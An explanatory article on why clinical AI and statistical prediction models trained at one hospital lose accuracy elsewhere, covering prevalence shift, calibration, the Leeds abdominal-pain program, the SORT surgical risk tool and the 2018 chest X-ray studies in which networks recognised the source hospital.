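# Clinical AI models trained at one hospital: why weaknesses stay hidden until they are used at others

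## Why a test at the training hospital can mislead

A clinical AI model is a computer program that estimates something about a patient, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease, from patterns in earlier patients' records or images. Those patients often come from a single site, meaning one hospital or hospital system with its own equipment, records and habits. For example, the four main public collections of chest X-rays each come from one site, according to Rafferty and Rajan (2025) in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*: Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Stanford Hospital, the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital in Spain.

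Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on other patients from the hospital where it was trained. Even a good, honestly obtained result can be a poor guide to accuracy at the next hospital. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites a survey of 86 radiology algorithms that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The survey found that 81% of the algorithms were less accurate on data from elsewhere, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A test at the training hospital can't show in advance whether a model will lose accuracy elsewhere.

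### What the usual test detects

Developers divide their patients into three groups. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, put 70% of the patients of two hospital systems into a training group, 10% into a tuning group and 20% into a test group. During training the network adjusts its internal numbers, nearly seven million of them in this case, until its output fits the known diagnoses. The tuning group serves to choose settings and to decide when to stop. The test group stays aside until the end. (Machine-learning papers often call the tuning group the "validation set", which confuses clinicians, for whom validation is the test of a finished model.)

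Testing on a separate group of patients guards against overfitting. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise chance details of its training patients, and then do well on them but badly on new patients. The test group exposes this, provided that developers do not use it repeatedly. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that repeated use lets information leak from the test patients into the model, so the reported accuracy becomes unrealistic over time.

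Dependence on the site is another matter. Suppose that a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and that the machine leaves a recognisable text label on the film. A network can raise its pneumonia score whenever it meets that label. The trick works just as well on the test patients, because the same machine took their films. The network has memorised nobody, and the pattern it uses is real, but only at that hospital. Zech and colleagues separate this from overfitting for the same reason: an overfitted network fails on new patients at home as well as abroad, whereas their networks did well on new patients at home. (Networks can even identify the hospital from the film, as the 2018 experiments found.)

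An internal test uses patients who were left out of the training data but come from the same site or sites. An external test uses patients from a site that supplied no training data. According to *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022), internal testing alone hides a site's biases in sampling, labelling and local disease management, because the test data are likely to contain the same biases.

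### Pneumothorax and triage

Much of the evidence concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall. Patients typically feel sudden pain on one side and are short of breath. On an upright X-ray, the air appears as a dark area without the fine markings of lung tissue, bounded by the thin line of the lung's edge. When the patient lies flat, the air collects elsewhere, and the X-ray may show little more than an unusually deep, dark angle beside the diaphragm. Air trapped under pressure can push the heart and windpipe towards the other side, which is an emergency. Doctors watch some cases and drain others with a needle or tube.

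Because minutes can matter, hospitals may want software that finds suspect films before a radiologist reaches them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Product Classification*, describes such software as an aid to prioritization and triage. The software moves a flagged film up the radiologist's worklist or notifies a clinician, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. RADIFY Triage, for example, removes no film from the queue and never marks a condition as absent, according to its FDA filing, which the firm Innolitics republishes. A pneumothorax it misses therefore keeps its ordinary place in the queue. A false alarm moves a harmless film ahead of others, and with enough false alarms the order of the worklist is no longer useful.

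### The measures

Suppose a hospital tests a pneumothorax model on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show the condition. The prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease, is 10%. The model gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which the model raises an alert | At 0.5, the model flags a film with a score of 0.6 and leaves one with 0.4 |
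| Sensitivity | The share of diseased patients the model flags | 90 of the 100 films with a pneumothorax: 0.90 |
| Specificity | The share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged | 810 of the 900 films without one: 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of flagged patients who have the disease | 90 of the 180 flagged films: 50% |
| AUC (also AUROC) | The chance that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it | 0.95: the diseased patient scores higher in 95 of 100 random pairs |
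| Calibration | Agreement between the risks a model states and the rates at which the event occurs | Of 50 films with a stated risk of 20%, about 10 show a pneumothorax |

A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The AUC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. For example, in *From X-Rays to AI*, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports that BriefCase, a pneumothorax triage device, had a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 90.8% and an AUC of 0.969 on 139 films with the condition and 480 without.

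### How one hospital differs from another

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* observes that most imaging models learn from a fixed dataset with one label definition, patient population, time period, scanner type and protocol. Any of these can differ at another hospital.

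Prevalence is the easiest difference between hospitals to measure. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The Indiana X-rays were all of outpatients.

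The mix of patients can also differ in age, severity of illness and other conditions. At Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, many of the abnormal films that an AI system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* attributes this to the training data, in which only 0.46% of films were labelled as showing such fractures. However, Castro and colleagues argue that a model still works elsewhere when only the population changes, as long as the training patients cover the range of the new patients and the model is not too simple.

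Image acquisition covers the scanner, its settings and how the image is processed. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour model trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner (3 tesla, a measure of magnetic strength) and then used on images from conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Differences in measurement cause the same problem for models that use numbers instead of images. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* finds that when measurements are less precise at the new hospital than at the old one, the model separates patients less well and its risk estimates are too extreme.

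Labels are a less obvious source of problems because they look like facts. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. Rafferty and Rajan show a Boston report on a patient sent "to evaluate for pneumonia", in which the radiologist found none but the labelling software recorded pneumonia. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) argues that chest X-ray models perform poorly at other hospitals because the labels shift, not the images. An ordinary external test cannot settle this, since a new hospital usually differs in both.

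Finally, clinical practice determines what data exist. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that changes its screening routine, which may lead doctors to order fewer of the laboratory tests a model relies on. Treatment also leaves traces in the data, such as the chest drain in an X-ray of a pneumothorax that doctors have already found.

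### Rarer disease or different-looking disease

A little notation separates two of these changes. Let *x* be the image and *y* the disease, present or absent. The probability of meeting a given image together with a given disease status is

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(x|y) describes how films look among patients with the disease and among patients without it. In a pure prevalence shift, only P(y) changes. For example, a smaller share of patients at the second hospital might have the disease, but films within each group would look the same as at the first. P(x|y) changes if the second hospital uses a new scanner or if its patients arrive with smaller, earlier lung collapses.

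*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also splits the same quantity as P(x) P(y|x), and uses "covariate shift" to mean that the images change while P(y|x), the risk that goes with a given image, stays the same. Castro and colleagues choose between the two forms by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so the disease causes the image and the first form fits. If the label is an outline that a radiologist draws on the scan, editing the image would change it, so the second form fits and a change in drawing habits is a change in P(y|x). Neither form neatly fits labels from radiology reports, because the radiologist may also have seen the blood tests.

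A change in prevalence alters the risk that goes with an identical film. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given a film x equal the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by P(x|y = present) / P(x|y = absent). If a film indicates a 50% risk at a hospital where 34% of patients have the disease, the same film indicates a risk of about 2% at a hospital where 1% have it and nothing else differs. A model that still outputs 50% at the second hospital is badly calibrated there.

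That error is easy to correct by rescaling the predicted risks to the new prevalence. But *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this assumes nothing else has changed, and that methods for correcting a change of scanner fail when prevalence has also changed. A hospital therefore has to identify what has changed before it can choose a correction.

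### The same model at 34% and at 1%

A change in prevalence affects the people who answer the alerts by changing the PPV. For example, a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90 might be used on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

At the first hospital 34% have the disease. The model flags 306 of the 340 who are ill and 66 of the 660 who are not, so 306 of 372 alerts are right, a PPV of about 82%. At the second hospital 1% have it. The model flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, so 9 of 108 alerts are right, about 8%. The model is identical and has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places. In general,

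PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same calculation applies to BriefCase. Its test films were 22% positive, which gives a PPV of about 75%. At 1% prevalence, the PPV would be about 9%. Zech and colleagues measured a similar gap between two hospitals. Their NIH-trained network was worse at telling patients with the disease from those without it at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, yet its PPV was 40.1% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at the NIH. They reset the threshold for each hospital to get a sensitivity close to 95%, and specificity was below 25% at both.

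None of this would change the AUC. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, so the prevalence of the disease, P(y), does not affect it. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if every stated risk were ten times too high.

A threshold set at one hospital can also fail unnoticed at another. Rafferty and Rajan trained a standard image network on the NIH films, fixed its thresholds there and applied them unchanged to the Spanish films. The AUC, averaged over six labels, fell only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.882, but specificity fell from 0.755 to 0.175.

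Several causes probably combined to lower the system's performance at Phu Tho. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at the hospital. The share of abnormal films was 48.4% in training and 27.9% at the hospital. If sensitivity and PPV were both 0.831 at the training prevalence, the change in prevalence alone would lower F1 to about 0.74, which is about half the fall. Other differences, in scanners, diseases or labels, would have to account for the rest.

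### Training at one site and testing at one site

A developer can train a model at one hospital and test it at others to show any weakness, though the model may not have one. The NIH-trained network of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana. Chance could easily explain that difference, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real loss.

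A test can also mislead when a model is trained at several hospitals and tested only there. When the same researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH films together, its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 in Indiana. Adding a second training hospital had not eliminated the problem, and the internal test did not reveal it. Single-site training may or may not produce a weakness, but testing only at sites that supplied training data conceals it.

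Routine use may not reveal the weakness either. Castro and colleagues note that patients in daily practice arrive without confirmed labels, which makes a model's accuracy hard or impossible to assess once it is running. One good external result also does not show that a model will work at every hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that accuracy must be expected to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time.

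## Prediction rules that lost accuracy in other hospitals, 1972 to 2017

In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds, England, tested a computer program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that had begun within the past week. The program was more accurate than the hospital's senior doctors. Later versions were much less accurate at other hospitals, for reasons that are still hard to separate.

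### The Leeds program

The program chose among seven explanations for the pain, including appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no cause. A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a standard form, and a research assistant typed the answers in. The program combined them by Bayes' rule, the method behind 60% of the 58 diagnostic programs that Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed:

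P(D|S) = P(S|D) P(D) / P(S)

P(D) is how common disease D is among the hospital's patients, and P(S|D) is how often patients with that disease show the set of findings S. The program calculated P(D|S), the probability of the disease given the findings, for each disease and listed the most probable one first. No hospital has enough patients to count every combination of findings, so such programs usually treat the findings as independent and multiply their separate frequencies.

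The frequencies came from earlier patients, and they made the program more accurate than clinicians' estimates did. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, ran the program twice on 472 patients, once with frequencies from 600 real cases and once with six clinicians' estimates. Rogers and colleagues report that it was correct in 91.1% of cases with the real frequencies and 82.2% with the estimates. The 600 cases were probably the patients from two Leeds hospitals whom Staniland, Ditchburn and de Dombal (1972) describe in *Clinical Presentation of Acute Abdomen*.

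In the 1971 trial, the program diagnosed 304 patients while the doctors treating them did not see its answers. It was right in 279 cases (91.8%), and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). It recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, while the senior doctors did so in 27.

This internal test took place under unusually good conditions. Hasman explains in a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, that the team had dropped the findings that different doctors interpreted differently and carefully defined the rest. The trial also led the doctors who supplied the program's information to work more carefully than usual. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then moved back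 towards the old level after it closed in August 1972.

### The program at other hospitals

Bayes' rule shows why such a program might fail elsewhere. Suppose a finding occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of patients with non-specific pain. In the 1971 trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. For a patient with the finding, the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain are (28/49) × (70/20), or 2 to 1.

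Now suppose a hospital sees more minor cases, with 12% appendicitis and 63% non-specific pain. These are roughly the proportions in the baseline data of a later British trial. The odds for the same patient become (12/63) × (70/20), or 2 to 3, so non-specific pain is the more likely diagnosis. A program that still used the Leeds proportions would give appendicitis as the diagnosis.

The probability that a patient with a given disease has particular symptoms, P(S|D), can also change between populations. Rogers and colleagues describe two studies of psychiatric programs, from 1972 and 1974, in which statistical rules were most accurate on the patients used to build them, less accurate on new patients from the same population and least accurate on patients from a different population. Decision trees, which ask a fixed series of questions, performed better on the different population. The reviewers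 say this is because most of the trees' rules did not come from any one population's records.

The early evidence on the Leeds method was less clear. A related program for dyspepsia (indigestion), using data from 360 Leeds patients, correctly diagnosed 63 of 86 patients in Bristol, or 73%. Its testers concluded that the method could be used in other hospitals without losing accuracy. But with so few patients, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 82%.

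*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a later, far larger trial with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. The program was right in 3,911 of the 5,739 cases (68.2%) where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known.

Adams and colleagues attribute the fall in the program's accuracy from 91.8% to 68.2% to the doctors who examined the patients. In 1971 they were registrars, who are experienced trainees, whereas in the new trial they were more junior. The fall should not be attributed to the move beyond Leeds, because two of the eight centres were in Leeds and supplied about 40% of the patients. The program had also stopped relying on Leeds frequencies and compared each patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries. Doctors skipped the program when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, and adding those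 cases back raises its accuracy to just over 70%.

The program still seems to have helped. The first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Much of the improvement came from the standard form. Doctors given only the form improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, while those also encouraged to use the computer reached 64.8%.

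Results were worse at three Scottish hospitals, where *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) compared a program for diagnosing abdominal pain, an amended version and the hospitals' doctors on 6,962 cases. The original program was right in 48–59% of cases, the amended version in 56–62% and the doctors in a constant 65%. The paper concludes that programs based on Bayes' rule have no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. That conclusion is too broad, given the improvement among junior doctors in the 1986 trial. But difficult patients alone are unlikely to explain the program's poor results, because they would probably have lowered the doctors' accuracy too.

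Hasman gives two reasons why the Leeds program was hard to move to other hospitals. Hospitals have different referral policies, which change how common each disease is among the patients who arrive. Doctors in different places also understood the terms on the form differently, which could make the program dangerous. Those hospitals had to train their doctors before the program worked well.

Software that reads clinical notes can still depend on how a hospital's staff write them. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* (2017) tested two programs, one developed at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the other at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah, at each other's sites. Each program extracted findings from emergency department notes and combined them in a Bayesian network, which can allow for findings that tend to occur together. The Pittsburgh program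 did almost as well in Utah as at home, but the Utah program lost accuracy in Pittsburgh, a difference that could not be seen from their home results, which were about equally good.

### Reproducibility and transportability

By the end of the 1990s, statisticians called a model reproducible if it worked on new patients of the same kind as those it was built on, and transportable if it worked on patients from another place or of another kind. The 304 patients in Leeds tested reproducibility, and the 6,962 in Scotland tested transportability. Altman wrote in *Prognosis and prognostic research* (2009) that success on the development data is not enough and that a model also needs evidence from other groups of patients.

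This distinction only partly matches the one between internal and external tests. A test at a second hospital is external, but it reveals little about transportability if that hospital serves similar patients and trains its doctors in the same way. The kind of patient can also change within one hospital. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) applied the Leeds method to 1,196 patients in the General Infirmary's emergency department, whereas the 1971 trial had covered only patients admitted to its surgical wards.

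### Good ranking, wrong risks

Many later models estimate a risk instead of choosing a diagnosis. The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), for example, estimates a patient's chance of dying within 30 days of an operation other than heart surgery. According to *Perioperative risk scores*, a 2024 review, it uses six facts known before the operation. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient:

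log odds of death = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

The *x* values describe the patient, each *b* is the weight on the corresponding *x*, and *a* is the intercept, which is the same for every patient.

SORT's developers built it on data from 11,219 British patients and tested it on another 5,569, according to *External validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*. In the second group, the AUC was 0.91, and SORT predicted 73 deaths while 87 patients died, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups came from one split dataset, so this was a test of reproducibility.

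A team then tested SORT on 360,140 patients in New Zealand. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, the 2019 result was an AUC of 0.906, almost the same as in Britain, but calibration was poor. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, a later Swedish study, reports that SORT greatly overestimated the New Zealand patients' risk of death.

Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. In a model like SORT, the weights determine that ranking, while the intercept raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk together. Illnesses that make surgery dangerous in one country tend to do so in another, so the weights remain fairly accurate. The intercept reflects whatever the six facts leave out, such as the quality of nursing or surgeons' willingness to operate on frail patients, and these vary from place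 to place.

The Leeds program was more vulnerable to changes in how common diseases were because it compared the probabilities of different diseases. Such a change could alter its answer even if each finding remained just as common among patients with a given disease.

A similar pattern appeared in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, an international study of 22,631 surgical patients that tested SORT and two older scores. Their AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.90, yet all three overestimated the risk of death. In *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call calibration the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) notes that a model that performs poorly in validation is more likely to have lost calibration than the ability to rank patients.

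A high AUC can also make a surgical model look better than it is. When the patients range from healthy people having minor operations to very ill people having emergency surgery, many pairs of patients are easy to rank by risk. The same model may do much worse among patients with similar risks, for whom a surgeon is more likely to want help.

Predicted risks can also remain accurate abroad. SORT was well calibrated at four Swedish university hospitals. The Swedish study suggests this is because its patients were similar to the British patients used to develop SORT in most respects other than the share with cancer.

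### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated risks to fit local results without rebuilding the model. If L is the log odds from the original model, the corrected value is

new log odds = α + βL

The simplest correction keeps the slope β at 1 and changes only α. The hospital chooses α so that the predicted number of deaths equals the number that occurred. This multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, like the correction for prevalence in the previous section.

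Changing the slope corrects a different error. If the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low, a β below 1 pulls them towards the middle. The table shows each correction separately.

| Original risk | Intercept changed to halve the odds | Slope changed to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% |

A hospital can estimate both numbers together by fitting a new logistic regression with the old model's log odds as its only input.

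Neither correction changes the order of the patients as long as β is positive, so the AUC stays the same. Recalibration can't fix poor ranking caused by doctors at the new hospital recording a finding differently. It also can't add information that the model lacks, so the New Zealand team added ethnicity and more detail on the type of surgery to produce a new model called NZRISK.

An average correction can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model overestimates risk for planned operations and underestimates it for emergencies, the predicted number of deaths may match the actual total even though the predictions for both groups are wrong.

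Finally, recalibration needs enough local outcomes. The British study that recounts SORT's history tested it on 3,305 abdominal surgery patients in private hospitals, where it predicted 25 deaths and 29 occurred. Because of chance variation, a count of 29 is consistent with a true average from about 19 to 42. A hospital with so few deaths can't tell whether the model needs correcting, or by how much.

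### What developers had tested when deep learning arrived

Statisticians had been asking for wider tests for years. In *Prognostic models* (1995), Wyatt and Altman argued that doctors rejected published models mainly because the models lacked clinical credibility and evidence of accuracy, generality and effectiveness. In *Building Reality Checks into the Translational Pathway for Diagnostic and Prognostic Models* (2018), Gillespie, Cordell and colleagues found that only 120 of the 2,147 published models they identified in PubMed, about 6%, had a separate external test.

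A deep learning network that reads an X-ray directly does not need a doctor to describe the findings on a form, which removes one of the two problems that Hasman identified. Differences in referral remain, and the network can also pick up details of the image that no doctor would have written down.

Even a developer who tested a model externally could conclude too much from the result. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take the word "validated" as approval for clinical use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster and three colleagues (2023), argues that accuracy varies between places and over time, and SORT is an example. Its predicted risks matched outcomes in four Swedish hospitals but not in New Zealand, and according to *Perioperative risk scores* they also drifted towards overestimation over time. A hospital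 adopting such a model would need to check it on its own patients and repeat the check later.

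## The first cross-hospital tests of chest X-ray networks, 2018

In November 2018 the journal *PLOS Medicine* published two studies that included external tests of chest X-ray networks, one for pneumothorax and the other for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues, who ran the pneumonia study, knew of no earlier test of whether networks for reading X-rays or scans worked at outside hospitals. A 2017 study of eye photographs had already tested performance at outside hospital systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983.

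### Pneumothorax detectors trained in San Francisco

Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, used 13,292 films from the University of California, San Francisco, of which 3,107 showed a pneumothorax. They wanted triage software for nights and weekends. Six radiologists graded each pneumothorax from the films as trace, small, moderate or large. Several of them regraded every positive film and every test film.

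For training, the team counted moderate and large cases as positive and left out small ones. It counted trace cases as negative, partly so that the negative films would include some with chest drains. The team trained 7,475 versions of the network with different settings and, before looking at the test films, chose one for its high sensitivity and one for its high specificity.

| Test films | AUC, high-sensitivity model | AUC, high-specificity model |
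|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, small cases left out | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| San Francisco, small cases counted as positive | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| NIH, all cases | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The NIH labels don't give the size of a pneumothorax, so it is fairer to compare the NIH results in the bottom row with the full San Francisco test set in the middle row. Comparing them with the top row would exaggerate the loss. The AUC was 0.07 and 0.11 lower at the NIH than on the full San Francisco set. Adding the small cases in San Francisco had already lowered it by 0.12 and 0.10, so the choice of which cases to count mattered about as much as the change of hospital.

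Even the fairer comparison is uncertain, because software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Taylor and colleagues cite a review in which a radiologist's reading agreed with the NIH pneumothorax label only about 60% of the time. A wrong label counts against a network that reads the film correctly. Cohen and colleagues later found that pneumothorax networks from several hospitals did better on their own hospital's films than on others, but they also did well on NIH films that radiologists had relabelled by hand. Only 72 of those relabelled films showed a pneumothorax.

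The San Francisco result may also have been too high. The team kept all films from an examination in the same group but did not do this for all films from a patient, so some test films could show patients whose other films were in the training data. A network that had memorised details of those patients would have had an advantage on this test.

The NIH films may have included more small cases, but a calculation from the paper's figures suggests that this only partly explains the models' lower sensitivity there. In San Francisco, the high-sensitivity model found 39% of small cases and 84% of larger ones, while the high-specificity model found 28% and 80%. At the NIH, they found 49% and 28% of all cases, respectively. If 78% of the NIH cases were small, that would explain the high-sensitivity model's result, but the high-specificity model should then have found about 39%. Allowing for trace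 cases or wrongly labelled films lowers that figure only to about 38%. The high-specificity model therefore seems to have lost sensitivity for some other reason as well, unless NIH cases were harder to see than San Francisco cases of the same size.

This loss would have been hard to notice in use. The share of pneumothorax cases the high-specificity model caught fell from 45% to 28%, but it raised false alarms on about 3% of films without a pneumothorax at both sites. Radiologists who judged it by its false alarms would have seen no change.

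Taylor and colleagues call their NIH test a preliminary step towards external validation because of the differences in labelling. The test gives reason to doubt that the San Francisco figures predict performance at other hospitals, but it can't show how much accuracy the models really lost.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 films: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They copied the design of CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia network trained on NIH films. They trained one network on NIH films, another on Mount Sinai films and a third on both, and kept all the Indiana films for testing. This gave five comparisons between an internal and an external test.

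| Training films | Internal AUC | External AUC | Fall too large to put down to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 in Indiana | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 in Indiana | No |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana | Yes |

The AUC fell significantly in three of the five. In Mount Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems* (2018), senior author Eric Oermann said that such models "can generalize well, but this cannot be taken for granted".

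Each row of the table compares one network on two sets of films, and one set may be harder to read. Comparing two networks on the same films avoids this problem. On Mount Sinai films, the network trained there had an AUC of 0.802 and the NIH-trained network 0.695, a gap of 0.107. On NIH films, the NIH-trained network had an AUC of 0.750 and the Mount Sinai-trained network 0.717, a gap of 0.033.

The NIH-trained network therefore trailed a locally trained network by more than its own fall of 0.055. The Mount Sinai-trained network trailed the NIH's own network by less than its fall at the NIH, because more than half of that fall came from films or labels on which even the NIH's network did poorly. The amount of training data may also matter, since Mount Sinai had 14,515 positive films and the NIH had 1,353.

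The predicted risks transferred between hospitals much less well than the ranking did. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai-trained network at the NIH, so its predicted risks varied far more than the real ones. The slope was 10.4 for the NIH-trained network at Mount Sinai, so its predictions varied far too little.

### How a film reveals its hospital

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Something other than its ability to detect pneumonia within each hospital must have raised the combined figure.

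The researchers suspected that the network could detect which hospital system a film came from. To test whether films contain this information, they trained a separate network to classify films by hospital system. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana films (95.6%).

The researchers then looked for the parts of a film that revealed which hospital it came from. They divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 squares and calculated how strongly each square indicated the NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 squares each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such squares. The corners were especially informative because technicians place a metal marker there to show the patient's left or right side, and the markers differ between hospitals.

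Removing the markers would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues suggest that networks can also use subtle differences in how a hospital takes, processes or compresses its images. The count of squares may overstate how widely these clues were spread, because each square in the network's final layer draws on an area of the film larger than the square itself.

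Rafferty and Rajan repeated the test on the four main public collections in 2025, and their network also identified the source almost perfectly. They used only films taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand, so a difference between bedside and standard films is unlikely to explain the result.

Recognising the hospital helps a pneumonia network only if the hospital predicts the label. Here it was a strong predictor, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai films were positive compared with 1.2% of NIH films, a ratio of about 28 to 1. A network trained on both hospitals therefore matches the labels better if it gives higher scores to films that look as if they came from Mount Sinai, but this doesn't help at a third hospital.

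The hospital-naming network shows that the X-rays contained information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. Zech's 2018 blog post about the study, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, gives some examples of what influenced a network's predictions. One NIH film had a higher pneumonia score than 97.5% of the collection. A map of the parts of the image that influenced the score showed that the network gave most weight to the lower edges and treated two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung as evidence against pneumonia. On films of enlarged hearts, the network responded to the heart, but in one case it also responded to the printed word "PORTABLE".

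These maps show a few chosen films, and the published paper calls such maps inexact, but they raise a problem that an external test can miss. Doctors everywhere use portable machines for the sickest patients, so a network that associates those machines with pneumonia may do well at other hospitals too, even though a doctor would learn little about the patient's lungs from its score.

### What sorting by hospital adds to the AUC

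The combined test set had 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses its figures to estimate how much the network could gain by recognising the hospital.

At the two hospitals' overall prevalences, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai test films and 266 of the NIH test films would show pneumonia. That leaves 5,519 and 21,796 without it. The AUC compares films in pairs, one with pneumonia and one without. The share of pairs that set a Mount Sinai case against an NIH film without pneumonia is

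(2,869 / 3,135) × (21,796 / 27,315) = 0.915 × 0.798 = 0.730

A program could ignore the lungs and simply give every Mount Sinai film the same high score and every NIH film the same low one. It would correctly rank every pair made up of a positive Mount Sinai film and a negative NIH film. Two films from the same hospital would tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The table compares this program with a network that also separates the hospitals perfectly but ranks films within each hospital as well as the jointly trained network did.

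| Film with pneumonia | Film without | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone | Ranked correctly by hospital and lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **AUC** | | | **0.86** | **0.93** |

Zech and colleagues ran the hospital-only test themselves after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and reported an AUC of 0.861. For the jointly trained network they reported 0.931, almost the same as the figure in the last column. The network could reach 0.931 even if it read films no better than its results at the separate hospitals suggest.

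Some of the separation between the hospitals may reflect real differences between patients. Mount Sinai's patients were older, 63 on average against 47 at the NIH, and many were too ill to leave the ward. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had seen no NIH films in training, so it could not have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, but it still had an AUC of 0.862 on the combined set. Training on both hospitals raised the combined AUC to 0.931 but hardly improved the ranking within either one. The AUC at Mount Sinai rose from 0.802 to 0.805, and at the NIH it was 0.733, compared with 0.750 for the network trained only on NIH films.

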